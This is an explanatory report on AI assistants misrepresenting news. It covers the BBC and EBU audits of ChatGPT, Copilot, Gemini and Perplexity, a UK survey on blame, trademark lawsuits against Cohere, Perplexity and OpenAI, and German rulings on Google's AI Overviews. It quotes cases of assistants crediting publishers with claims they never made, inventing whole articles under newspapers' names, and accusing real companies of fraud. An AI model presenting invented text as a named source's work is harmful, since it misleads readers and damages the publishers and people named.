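The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest audit of such answers with the BBC in mid-2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it since. The EBU was still relying on the results in July 2026, when it called for rules on AI and news at an event alongside a UN meeting, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

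A newer test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The results are encouraging evidence that chatbots can resist propaganda, but the test did not measure whether answers credited publishers correctly.

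The share of people who use AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's yearly survey. In Britain, a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom found that one in five people use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*).

### The BBC's first audit

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. It gave the assistants access to its website for the test. BBC journalists graded the answers on seven criteria, including accuracy, attribution and impartiality (Price, 2025, *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news*). The BBC published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*.

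The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers, and at least a minor problem in 91%. *Groundbreaking BBC research shows issues with over half the answers* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the BBC's summary, reports that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates, and that 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. These percentages have different bases (all answers, answers citing the BBC, and individual quotations), so they cannot be added together.

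The errors credited to the BBC matter most for attribution. Perplexity described Iran's actions in the Middle East conflict as "restrained" and Israel's as "aggressive", and cited the BBC, whose article did not describe them that way. Gemini wrote that Britain's National Health Service advises against vaping as a way to stop smoking, although the BBC had reported the opposite. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, "but perhaps not as high as we found".

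### Twenty-two broadcasters, four assistants

The BBC had tested one publisher's material, mostly in one language. To find out whether the problem was wider, 22 public broadcasters, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

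For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it "editorialised" by adding a point of view that the cited source had not expressed. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

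They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and some kind of issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues. The quotation column covers only answers that contained direct quotations, and the last column covers only answers that used or named the broadcaster as a source.

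| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Quotations | Context | Views wrongly added under the broadcaster's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% | 23% | 3% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% | 10% | 7% |

Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with serious sourcing problems. Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with such problems from 31% to 18%. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

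An answer could count towards the EBU's 45% figure because it lacked a link or left out context, even if every statement in it was true. This makes the figure easy to misread, because the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), continues "45% of the time". A closer measure of misrepresentation is 15%, the share of answers referring to a participating broadcaster's content that got that content seriously wrong. The EBU also had no comparison group, since nobody graded ordinary news articles by the same rules.

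The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Some of this variation probably comes from how well the assistants handle different languages, and some from how strictly each newsroom graded. The EBU says it did not design the study to compare countries.

For the BBC alone, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first audit to 37% of 237 in the second. That drop is too large to be chance, but the two tests differed. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first audit, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. But the broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it included fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. The models have also changed since then. By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, which produced the second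 audit's ChatGPT answers. The percentages therefore describe the products of mid-2025, but the kinds of error are still a useful guide to what can go wrong.

### An answer about the Los Angeles fires

On 3 June 2025 the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the recent fires in Los Angeles had started. Gemini replied that the exact causes of some fires were still unknown, but that "CBC News reports highlight that climate change significantly contributed to the conditions". It introduced its list of causes with "according to CBC News" and ended by saying that CBC News "emphasizes" the role of human-caused climate change.

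The answer included five links, which led to NPR, the research group World Weather Attribution, a site about wildfires, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American broadcaster PBS. None led to CBC, and the sentence about CBC's reports linked to NPR. CBC's journalists searched their own coverage for the origin of the statements and found only interviews with experts.

Gemini's answer misattributed the finding that climate change had made the fires more likely. Researchers did find this, so a fact-checker who looked only at the science might pass the answer. But when CBC interviews a climate scientist, the scientist is what Goffman calls the principal, the person committed to the claim, and CBC is reporting it. Gemini's wording presented CBC as the principal. That can damage a public broadcaster that must be impartial, even when the claim is correct.

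Copilot made the same mistake with the German broadcaster ZDF, crediting "an analysis by ZDFheute" with Imperial College London researcher Clair Barnes's finding about the fires. Gemini's answer to the Swedish broadcaster SVT also included the claim that "critics, including SVT" argued that Viktor Orbán had undermined democratic institutions in Hungary, although SVT had only reported such criticism.

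A language model can write "CBC News reports" without having any such report in its input, whereas a journalist who uses the phrase has normally read the report. The journalists who checked the assistants' answers found incorrect or uncheckable claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers, but in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. As the EBU suggests, the request to use CBC sources may have prompted the wording, with Gemini naming CBC without using it as a source. If so, people who ask about the fires without naming a broadcaster would see fewer false attributions. But the other three assistants received the same kind of request and rarely responded this way.

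Links can also mislead. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of them "ceremonial citations" because they made an answer look well researched without supporting it. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. One of the nine was a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. Other assistants made up web addresses on broadcasters' sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a polarising topic would think NRK had quietly deleted an article.

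The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes two different ways a credit to a news source can fail. Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and cited a 2023 CBC story. CBC had reported that number, but two more countries had joined by the time Copilot answered. A better link would have helped readers notice the story's date. In the other case, Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute on 1tv.ge, a Georgian broadcaster's site, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". No link could have supported that statement, because the broadcaster had taken no position.

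Few readers are likely to check the linked sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The journalists in the audit reported that working through a single answer could take several hours.

### The auditors' interest and the companies' replies

Some of the broadcasters were in dispute with the AI companies they were judging. The BBC has tried to block AI companies from its content and threatened Perplexity with legal action in 2025, according to IPPR's *Revealed*, a British think tank's analysis of the news sources that AI companies use. CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that the BBC used its first audit to argue that publishers should control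 whether and how AI companies use their content. After the second audit, the EBU and other media groups launched a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out" to make AI companies take more responsibility for the news they pass on, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the audit.

This interest is a reason for caution about borderline grades, since a journalist may be quick to call a distortion of their own newsroom's work "significant". Some features of the audit limit that risk. The graders did not know which assistant they were judging, and project teams at each broadcaster rechecked the evidence for every significant issue. The results also do not match the pattern of legal disputes, as Perplexity had the fewest significant issues. CBC's own staff were also better placed than an outsider to find out whether CBC had said something. Still, the people who rechecked the grades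 also worked for the broadcasters, and an independent panel grading a sample of the same answers would have been more convincing.

Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the audit. In everyday use, ChatGPT appears to respect the BBC's block, so IPPR found the BBC missing from its answers. The audit therefore shows what assistants do with a broadcaster's material when they can reach it, but not how often ordinary users see a false credit to the BBC.

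Reuters asked the companies about the findings. Its story, carried by The Express Tribune (2025), sets out positions they had already taken:

- Google says on Gemini's website that it welcomes feedback to help it improve the assistant.
- OpenAI and Microsoft had said that they were working to reduce hallucinations, meaning false or misleading output.
- Perplexity says that one of its "Deep Research" modes is 93.9% accurate on factual questions.

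None of this covers claims credited to the wrong publisher, and a system could score well on factual accuracy while naming the wrong source. Perplexity's figure is also for a different mode than the free default that the broadcasters tested.

### What people said about blame

Alongside the second audit, the BBC and the polling company Ipsos published *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, which included a survey of about 2,000 UK adults. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) quotes the BBC's account of the answers. The table keeps the BBC's wording where the wording affects the meaning.

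| Share of UK adults | View |
|---|---|
| 36% | AI providers should "ensure the accuracy and quality of AI responses" |
| 31% | The government or regulators should "set and enforce the rules" |
| 23% | News providers "should carry responsibility for content associated with their name", even when AI summarising caused the error |
| 35% | The news source "should be held responsible" when AI-generated news contains mistakes, a view with which these people "instinctively agree" |

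In the table, the shares of people who blame the publisher are 23% and 35%. They differ because people were responding to different things, so they are not two estimates of one quantity. With 2,000 respondents, chance would normally move either figure by only about two percentage points, too little to explain the 12-point gap.

The 23% belongs with the 36% and the 31%. They add up to 90%, which fits a question where respondents picked one party from a list and the rest gave another answer or none. If so, someone who thought both Google and the BBC had a duty would have had to decide whose was greater. The 35% agreed with a statement about the news source alone, which they could do while also holding others responsible. The same person could therefore be among the 36% who look to AI providers and the 35% who would hold the source responsible. People also tend to agree with statements that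 a pollster puts to them, and "instinctively" suggests a first reaction rather than a considered view.

Another difference is that the 36%, 31% and 23% concern who has a duty to keep the answers accurate, make the rules or look after a name, while the 35% concerns who is to blame once something has gone wrong. A person might want Google to prevent errors and still hold the BBC responsible for one that got through.

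The EBU quotes the researchers' explanation that people hold publishers responsible because a trusted source "should protect how your work is represented". Readers can hold this view without believing that the BBC wrote the false sentence, much as people expect a company to act against counterfeits of its products. Publishers often cannot meet this expectation for AI rewrites. The BBC could not see the summaries that iPhones were showing under its name, and a broadcaster cannot see the answers that Gemini gives in private conversations.

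In the same research, when asked about an AI news summary that contained errors, 42% said they would trust the original news source less, more than the 35% who would hold the source responsible. A reader may decide that the BBC did nothing wrong and still hesitate the next time its name appears in an AI answer.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In another survey, Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, 63% of UK adults looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media. That is twice the 31% in the survey on errors, where the question was about who should deal with mistakes in the news rather than who should govern AI in general.

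### Stated views and real errors

The survey is good evidence that a sizeable minority of British adults accept the principle that a publisher is responsible for what appears under its name. This matters to publishers deciding whether to let assistants use their work, and to regulators who might otherwise assume that everyone blames the AI company.

The survey is weaker evidence of how people react to an actual error. The people surveyed knew from the question that the news contained a mistake and that AI was involved. Someone who read an iPhone alert under the BBC's name saying that Luigi Mangione had shot himself knew neither. Many such readers would believe it and blame nobody. Those who later learned the truth might blame the BBC more than the survey suggests, because they had not been told that Apple's software wrote the line. Others might not remember which publisher the alert named.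 The survey cannot show which of these reactions is most common, or how long any loss of trust lasts.

In BBC research, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Someone who trusts a summary has some reason to look for the source of an error in the original article. The publisher's name can also make the answer more believable. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey which found that AI answers are only as trusted as the news brands they cite. If so, when Gemini falsely credits CBC, it gains some of CBC's credibility and puts CBC's reputation at risk.

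To measure blame directly, researchers would have to show people the same false statement with different credits and labels, then ask who said it and who was at fault. Some experiments on disclosure have begun to do this. The survey also covers only the UK, where the BBC dominates the news. Readers elsewhere, or readers of a small local paper they barely know, may not expect a publisher to monitor the use of its name in the same way.

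## Advance v. Cohere: invented articles under real publishers' trademarks

In a US lawsuit, Advance Local Media (2025) and 13 other publishers, including The Guardian, Forbes and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, accuse the Canadian AI company Cohere of infringing their copyrights and trademarks. They allege that its model invented whole articles and presented them under newspapers' names. Gemini's false credit to CBC covered only a few sentences in an answer about real fires.

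### With retrieval on and off

Cohere sells language models called Command, mainly to businesses, and offers a free trial on a chat page. Users can turn web retrieval on or off. When it is on, the system fetches documents that match the question and passes them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. When it is off, the model relies only on its training and cannot open an article that a user asks for.

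The publishers allege that with retrieval off, Command often makes up the text of the article instead. In the complaint's example, Command was asked for a Guardian story of 7 October 2024 about survivors of the massacre at the Nova music festival in Israel returning to the site a year later. It produced a story about a 2020 mass shooting in Canada. The headline, "Nova Scotia massacre survivors return to site one year on", was almost the same as the real one. Command named The Guardian as the publisher and Luke Harding as the writer, and gave a publication date more than two years before the real story appeared. It also quoted Tom Bagley, who had died in the shooting, on going back to the scene. According to the complaint, Command did not indicate that The Guardian had never published the story.

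The publishers make a different complaint about Command's answers when retrieval is on. Asked what the Toronto Star had said about tickets for Taylor Swift's concerts, Command began "The Toronto Star reported that Ticketmaster has paused ticket transfers". It then followed the newspaper's article closely, including the same fan's stolen tickets and the same closing criticism of Ticketmaster. The publishers attack this summary under copyright, saying that it copied the Star's phrasing and structure and left users with no need to read the article. They do not say that the credit to the Star was false.

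Copyright protects the way an article presents facts but not the facts themselves, so a summary that reports them in a different order and in different words does not infringe. The judge let the claim over summaries go ahead because some of Command's answers were nearly identical to the originals. One reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes. Copyright does little against an invented article, which may copy only a headline. The publishers therefore turned to trademark law, which protects their names.

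### What US trademark law asks

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that tells buyers whose product they are getting. Three parts of the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, matter here:

- Trademark infringement (15 U.S.C. 1114) is the unauthorised use of a registered mark in a way that is likely to confuse buyers.
- False designation of origin (15 U.S.C. 1125(a)) is a similar misuse of a name or mark, which the owner need not have registered.
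- Dilution (15 U.S.C. 1125(c)) is a use that makes a famous mark less distinctive, known as blurring, or harms its reputation, known as tarnishment.

The first two share a test. The publisher must own a valid mark, and the other company must have used it in commerce without consent, in a way likely to confuse consumers about the "origin or sponsorship" of what they are getting. Origin roughly matches Goffman's role of author, and sponsorship his role of principal. Someone confused about origin is wrong about who wrote the text, while someone confused about sponsorship may know that a model wrote it but think that The Guardian approved it.

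Courts in New York usually judge the likelihood of confusion by eight factors, including how strong the mark is, how similar the two marks are, whether there is evidence of actual confusion and how sophisticated the buyers are. Dilution does not require confusion, but the general public across the United States must widely recognise the mark. The publishers did not accuse Cohere of dilution.

Trademark law also provides a defence called nominative fair use, which lets a company use another's mark when it needs the mark to refer to that company or its product, as long as it does not imply affiliation or endorsement. A shop can advertise a second-hand Chanel handbag as a Chanel handbag, and a newspaper can write "The Guardian reports". Cohere argued that Command used publishers' names in much the same way.

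### Judge McMahon's answers to Cohere

Cohere asked the federal court in Manhattan to throw out the trademark claims before either side had gathered evidence. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected each of Cohere's arguments and refused the request on 13 November 2025 (McMahon (2025), in *Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*). *Cited and Indicted* (2025), a note by the law firm Thompson Coburn, calls this refusal the most novel aspect of the case.

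Cohere first denied that it had used the marks in commerce, because its customers pay for access to the model rather than for any particular answer, and only the person who asks sees the answer. McMahon replied that the free trial exists to win paying customers and that its users see the marks. The false credits could also divert readers and subscriptions from the publishers. Cohere objected that the examples came from the publishers' investigators rather than real customers, but courts routinely accept an investigator's results at this stage. Cohere also denied putting the marks on products to pass them off as the publishers' work, but McMahon said the publishers had alleged exactly that, "a classic passing-off claim".

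Cohere also argued that the publishers had not described any real person whom Command had confused, and had not gone through the eight factors. McMahon held that they did not need to. The factors are mainly for comparing two similar marks, and Command had displayed marks indistinguishable from the publishers' own. She found confusion plausible because users could not readily tell that the articles were false, and especially likely because publishers had announced deals to license their work to other AI companies. A user who has heard of such deals has some reason to think that a Guardian article in a chatbot appears with The Guardian's permission, and that mistake becomes easier to make as the deals become more common.

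Cohere argued that its use of the marks was nominative fair use because they merely identified the article the user had asked for. The publishers replied that by this logic anyone could use Chanel's name to "identify" handbags that Chanel had not made, and McMahon agreed. The Guardian's name in the Nova Scotia story did not refer to anything the newspaper had published.

Finally, Cohere relied on the Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* to argue that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as text. McMahon read the decision more narrowly, as barring certain claims of reverse passing off, in which a company presents someone else's content as its own. The publishers alleged the opposite, that Cohere presented its own content as theirs. For AI rewrites in general, this means a publisher has a much stronger trademark claim when an operator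 puts the publisher's name on text that isn't the publisher's than when an operator uses the publisher's reporting without naming it.

The ruling does not decide whether Cohere is liable. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they could plausibly support a legal claim. McMahon did not find that Command had confused anyone, or that customers had received invented articles outside the publishers' tests. Cohere can also still argue fair use. McMahon wrote in a heading that the defence "does not apply", but in the text below called its application doubtful and left the decision for later. To win, the publishers will probably need evidence of how often people ask for an article with retrieval off, and of what they believe when they get one. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in June 2026, when a magistrate judge ordered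 the publishers to hand over their newsroom policies on AI, as Weld (2026) reported in *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

### The suits against Perplexity and OpenAI

The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, had already sued Perplexity in 2024, partly over false attribution. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that a judge let the case continue in August 2025, in a decision on whether the New York court had jurisdiction.

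Unlike Command with retrieval off, Perplexity searches the web for its answers. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, has said the product's core rule is to "only say what you can cite", which should reduce invented text. The complaint in *Encyclopædia Britannica, Inc. and Merriam-Webster, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2025) quotes this rule and alleges that Perplexity credits the two publishers with invented text anyway. It claims false designation of origin and dilution. Its trademark section describes the invented text only in general terms, although the EBU's audit of the same year found specific cases, such as the answer about Elon Musk that Perplexity credited to 1tv.ge.

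In the same complaint, Britannica makes an argument that is absent from the Cohere case, that Perplexity presented an incomplete text as the whole article under Britannica's name. When a user asked for exact passages from Britannica's article on physics, Perplexity reproduced the sections on quantum mechanics and fundamental forces word for word, but left out the sections between them, on relativity and conservation laws, without saying so. This claim seems weaker than the one about invented text, because every word was Britannica's and a request for "exact passages" is not clearly a request for the whole article. It would be stronger if the omission had changed the meaning of the rest, as omitting "semi-final" did in the BBC's darts alert.

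In its first response, in November 2025, Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss one claim, about its answers to users (Weld, 2025, *Perplexity Asks Judge To Toss User AI Output Claim*). That was a copyright claim (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit*), so the response did not test either theory. A month later The New York Times (2025) sued Perplexity over both invented text and undisclosed omissions, in almost the same terms as Britannica had.

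Britannica and Merriam-Webster then sued OpenAI, which runs the largest chatbot, on 13 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sue OpenAI* (2026). They made the same trademark argument, and the law firm Reed Smith, in *Citation frustration part II*, quotes their claim that the names lead users to believe ChatGPT's inventions are "factually correct, complete, and authoritative". The firm points out that the trademark claim does not depend on proving that OpenAI copied anything, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. In early November 2026, publishers suing OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling on whether its use of their work was fair under copyright law, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. A fair use ruling for OpenAI would not settle who is responsible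 for false attributions.

Dilution claims face a different obstacle, because the law requires the mark itself to be famous, and a popular publication is not enough. Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag, CNET and Mashable, accused OpenAI of diluting seven of its marks, and alleged that ChatGPT sometimes credited its publications with things they had not written. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, let the claim proceed for Mashable alone. Ziff Davis had alleged that Mashable built its reputation "under the MASHABLE Mark", but for the other six it described only well-known websites. Some of the six had more reported visitors than Mashable, so the result reflects how Ziff Davis's lawyers wrote the complaint more than which names people know. Stein did not decide whether a false credit dilutes a mark.

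PCMag was among the six, so to sue Google over the false headline about the drone ban, it would have to make a better case for its fame or rely on confusion. A small local newspaper would have little hope of showing that the general public across the country recognises its name.

No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether an AI system that falsely credits text to a publisher infringes or dilutes the publisher's trademark. In February, Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) still described such claims as untested. It also reported Perplexity's reply that merely citing a source does not suggest an affiliation with it. That is a reasonable defence of an ordinary link, since few people think a newspaper has endorsed the text that cites it, but it is less convincing when an answer is presented as a copy of the newspaper's own article.

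### Would an AI label prevent confusion?

McMahon's ruling does not discuss disclaimers or AI labels. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would probably not have helped Cohere much, because Command also delivers real articles. With retrieval on, it produced almost all of a Business Insider story about two hours after publication. Someone who knows they are using an AI system can therefore still believe that it has fetched a real Guardian article. A notice would have to contradict the credit, by saying that The Guardian did not write the text, to remove the confusion. Leaving out the false credit would be simpler. Reed Smith advises companies to show a publisher's name only when retrieval confirms that the text matches the source.

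Labels suit summaries better than invented articles. Reed Smith also suggests wording that separates AI-generated summaries from content a publisher has endorsed. Apple's label, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", addresses confusion about origin but not about sponsorship. A label that said "The BBC has not reviewed this summary" would address both. Britannica's complaint about omissions would be even easier to address, because a note could disclose that paragraphs were missing.

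A label is a less direct answer to a dilution claim, because the publisher does not have to prove confusion. Readers might know that a model wrote a bad article and still think a little less of the newspaper named on it. People in the BBC and Ipsos survey predicted a loss of trust, which suggests that this could happen, but the survey did not test labels, and a loss of trust does not by itself prove dilution.

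### Accurate paraphrases and false ones

An accurate paraphrase with a proper credit is probably safe under trademark law. "The Toronto Star reported" refers to the newspaper that did report the story. The publishers in the Cohere case say that even correct credits hurt them, because users trust the answer more and have less reason to visit the source. That may be true, but those users are not confused about who reported the story. If the paraphrase also uses its own words and structure, copyright will not stop it either, so the publisher can lose readers to the summary without having a good claim under either law.

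An AI-written article with every fact right would still mislead readers if it appeared as The Guardian's own work. Whether readers take the words to be the publisher's or someone else's account of what the publisher said therefore matters more than accuracy. On that view, Google's headline "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again" is closer to passing off than the Toronto Star summary is, even though it is a much smaller matter, because it appeared in place of The Verge's own headline. Google could answer that The Verge's name correctly identified the page behind the link. McMahon did not have to consider that answer, because there was no page behind the Nova Scotia story.

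False paraphrases of real articles are the hardest to classify. If Command had written that the Toronto Star reported the cancellation of the concerts, it would have cited a real article in a real newspaper but described it wrongly. Britannica's theory would cover such a sentence if courts accept that a false credit suggests the publisher's approval. Cohere or Perplexity would reply that misdescribing a newspaper's article is different from claiming to speak for the newspaper. Trademark law would in any case help only the newspaper, so a person harmed by the sentence would need another kind of claim, such as liability for false statements, which was at issue in the German case about AI Overviews.

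## The Munich ruling on whose statement an AI Overview is

The US trademark claims against Cohere concern newspapers' names on text that the newspapers did not write. In Germany, two publishing companies went to court because Google's AI Overviews contained false accusations against them. Google argued that it was only showing information from other websites. LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, treated the accusations as Google's own statements and ordered Google to stop showing most of them (case 26 O 869/26, 28 May 2026).

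### The search and the complaints

The first company sells the publications of 12 publishing brands through its online shop, Verlagshaus24. The second, which the first owns, publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") returned an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word.

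The overview described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the companies lured customers into subscriptions, demanded payment from people who had already paid, and often changed their names so that they were hard to trace. It ended with advice, such as not paying unjustified bills. A second search, on 26 January, produced a different text with a new accusation about unexpected bills after phone calls. Google's system had mixed the publishers up with other firms, and both overviews cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

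The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. A search on 10 February still returned a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. Google therefore argued that the court had nothing left to forbid.

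### Google's own words

Under German law, someone whose reputation is under attack can require a *Störer*, or "disturber", to stop, even if the disturber is not at fault. A direct disturber causes the harm itself, while an indirect one contributes to harm that someone else causes. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, decided in 2018 that a search engine is normally an indirect disturber and has to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that people cannot make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that no search engine could check every page in advance.

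An operator loses this protection if it adopts other people's content as its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user would think the operator had taken responsibility for it. This is close to asking who the principal is in Goffman's sense, meaning the party committed to the statement's content.

The Munich court found that the overviews went well beyond a list of links and extracts. They answered the question with "Yes", sorted the accusations under headings that none of the linked pages used, and added advice. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms, so the court held it responsible for the overviews.

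The court gave the most weight to the connection that the AI Overview had invented between the publishers and the other firms. None of the linked pages made that connection or accused the publishers of switching between those firms' names. It also doubted that an ordinary search would have shown the law firm's article at all, let alone as the first source.

The court then explained why the earlier decisions did not protect Google. A search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists, so it cannot easily investigate what they say. But Google could check an overview against the pages it was based on without contacting anyone. AI Overviews are also not essential, because people can still find their way around the internet with ordinary results. The court distinguished a 2013 decision that had similarly limited an operator's liability for autocomplete suggestions, because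 a suggestion only helps to form a question and the overview answered one.

If the court had applied the rule for search engines, the publishers might have had nobody to sue. The linked sites had never made the accusation, so the publishers could not demand that they withdraw it. Google could have left any false statement online unless it was obviously unlawful. Many false accusations are not obviously unlawful, because showing that they are false takes some investigation.

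The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects companies that host other people's content from liability until they learn that the content is illegal. The court held that Google also could not use this immunity, because it was doing more than hosting.

The court did not settle whether an operator must check its overviews before anyone complains. It was willing to consider a duty that begins only with a complaint, but the publishers had complained by two routes. It rejected the idea that Google has to act only on obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of two rulings, suggests that the duty to check may matter more to operators than whose statement an overview is.

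The court classed the sentence about dubious business practices as an opinion. German law can protect even unfounded opinions, but this one lost its protection mainly because it rested on the false connection. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm produced the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction. In Goffman's terms, the court treated Google as the principal of a statement that nobody at Google was committed to.

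### Why the links and the AI heading did not help

Google argued the links showed users where the information came from, so users would not think Google was vouching for it. It also said users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court replied that the overview contained claims that were not in the linked pages. It added that users' ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it.

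German courts already apply this principle to the "front-page reader", who glances at a newspaper's front page and reads no further. If a front-page statement makes complete sense by itself, the publisher is liable for it even if the article inside gives a different picture. Courts have extended the rule to short teasers on websites and in apps. The Munich court considered AI Overviews similar because they give a complete answer that readers normally have no reason to check. It also noted that overviews would be much less useful if people had to open every link to check them.

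The text appeared under the heading "Übersicht mit KI" ("overview with AI"), and a menu beside it opened a box with more information. The heading disclosed how Google had produced the answer but did not reduce Google's responsibility for it. If anything, it supported the publishers' case, because it identified the text as the output of a feature Google had added to its own search engine.

The court observed that nothing in the overview indicated it might be unreliable. A notice like the one in Discover, "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", would have addressed that point but probably would not have changed the result, because readers cannot tell from a general warning which sentence is false, and the court had already assumed that users might know AI makes errors.

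### The order and its limits

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. The court refused to limit the order to Germany. It also did not accept that the problem was over once the texts had changed, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims and could not rule out that its system would produce them again.

The publishers lost on two points. First, they did not disprove the claim that they worked with a debt collection company, and the court did not think it damaging enough to make Google prove it true. Second, the court refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it held that neither overview contained this claim and that readers could at most have inferred it. Yet the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends by warning of such a scheme in almost the same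 words. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, issued without a full trial. The publishers only had to make their case credible, which they did partly with a sworn statement that they had no connection to the other firms. Google had to show that the more damaging factual claims were true. It relied on negative customer reviews, but the court did not accept unverified reviews by unknown users as evidence that the complaints were justified. The publishers did not ask for damages in these proceedings.

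Google told reporters it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Xpert.Digital's *If AI lies, Google is liable!* (2026) quotes a Google statement that the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors" rather than how AI Overviews present web content in general. This fairly describes the order, which covers only certain claims about two companies. The court's reasoning is much broader, because every AI Overview is written in the system's own words. No appeal court appears to have ruled on the case by early December 2026.

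### Rulings in Berlin, Aachen and the United States

Four days after the Munich decision, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of the same product. A company in a perfume group wanted to stop AI Overviews and AI Mode from naming its brands when people asked for "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known ones. Under EU trademark law, the company had to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication.

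The Berlin court refused the injunction. It held that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the text, and would not have needed to even if the AI had not expressly mentioned its sources. The court also found that Google did not steer the text's content, which depended on what others had published.

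Another law firm, SKW Schwarz, argues in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) that the two rulings need not contradict each other, because the Berlin texts largely stayed within the content of the linked search results, while the Munich texts added accusations and advice. Grünecker is more critical of the Munich ruling and doubts that a natural-language summary should automatically count as the operator's statement.

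Differences in the facts and the area of law can explain why Google won one case and lost the other, but not why one court thought Google controlled the text through its algorithms while the other thought it had no decisive influence on the content. The courts also disagreed about how an ordinary user understands an AI Overview, and neither cited a survey or experiment on this. The British survey on blame suggests that people are divided, although it asked who should be responsible for errors, not whose statement an AI answer is.

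At least one other German court has followed Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a case in which AI Mode confused a doctor with another former professor. When someone searched for the doctor's name and the German word for a suspension from work, the answer attributed the other man's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. The doctor reported the mistake to Google on 28 August 2026, the day he learned of it, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either.

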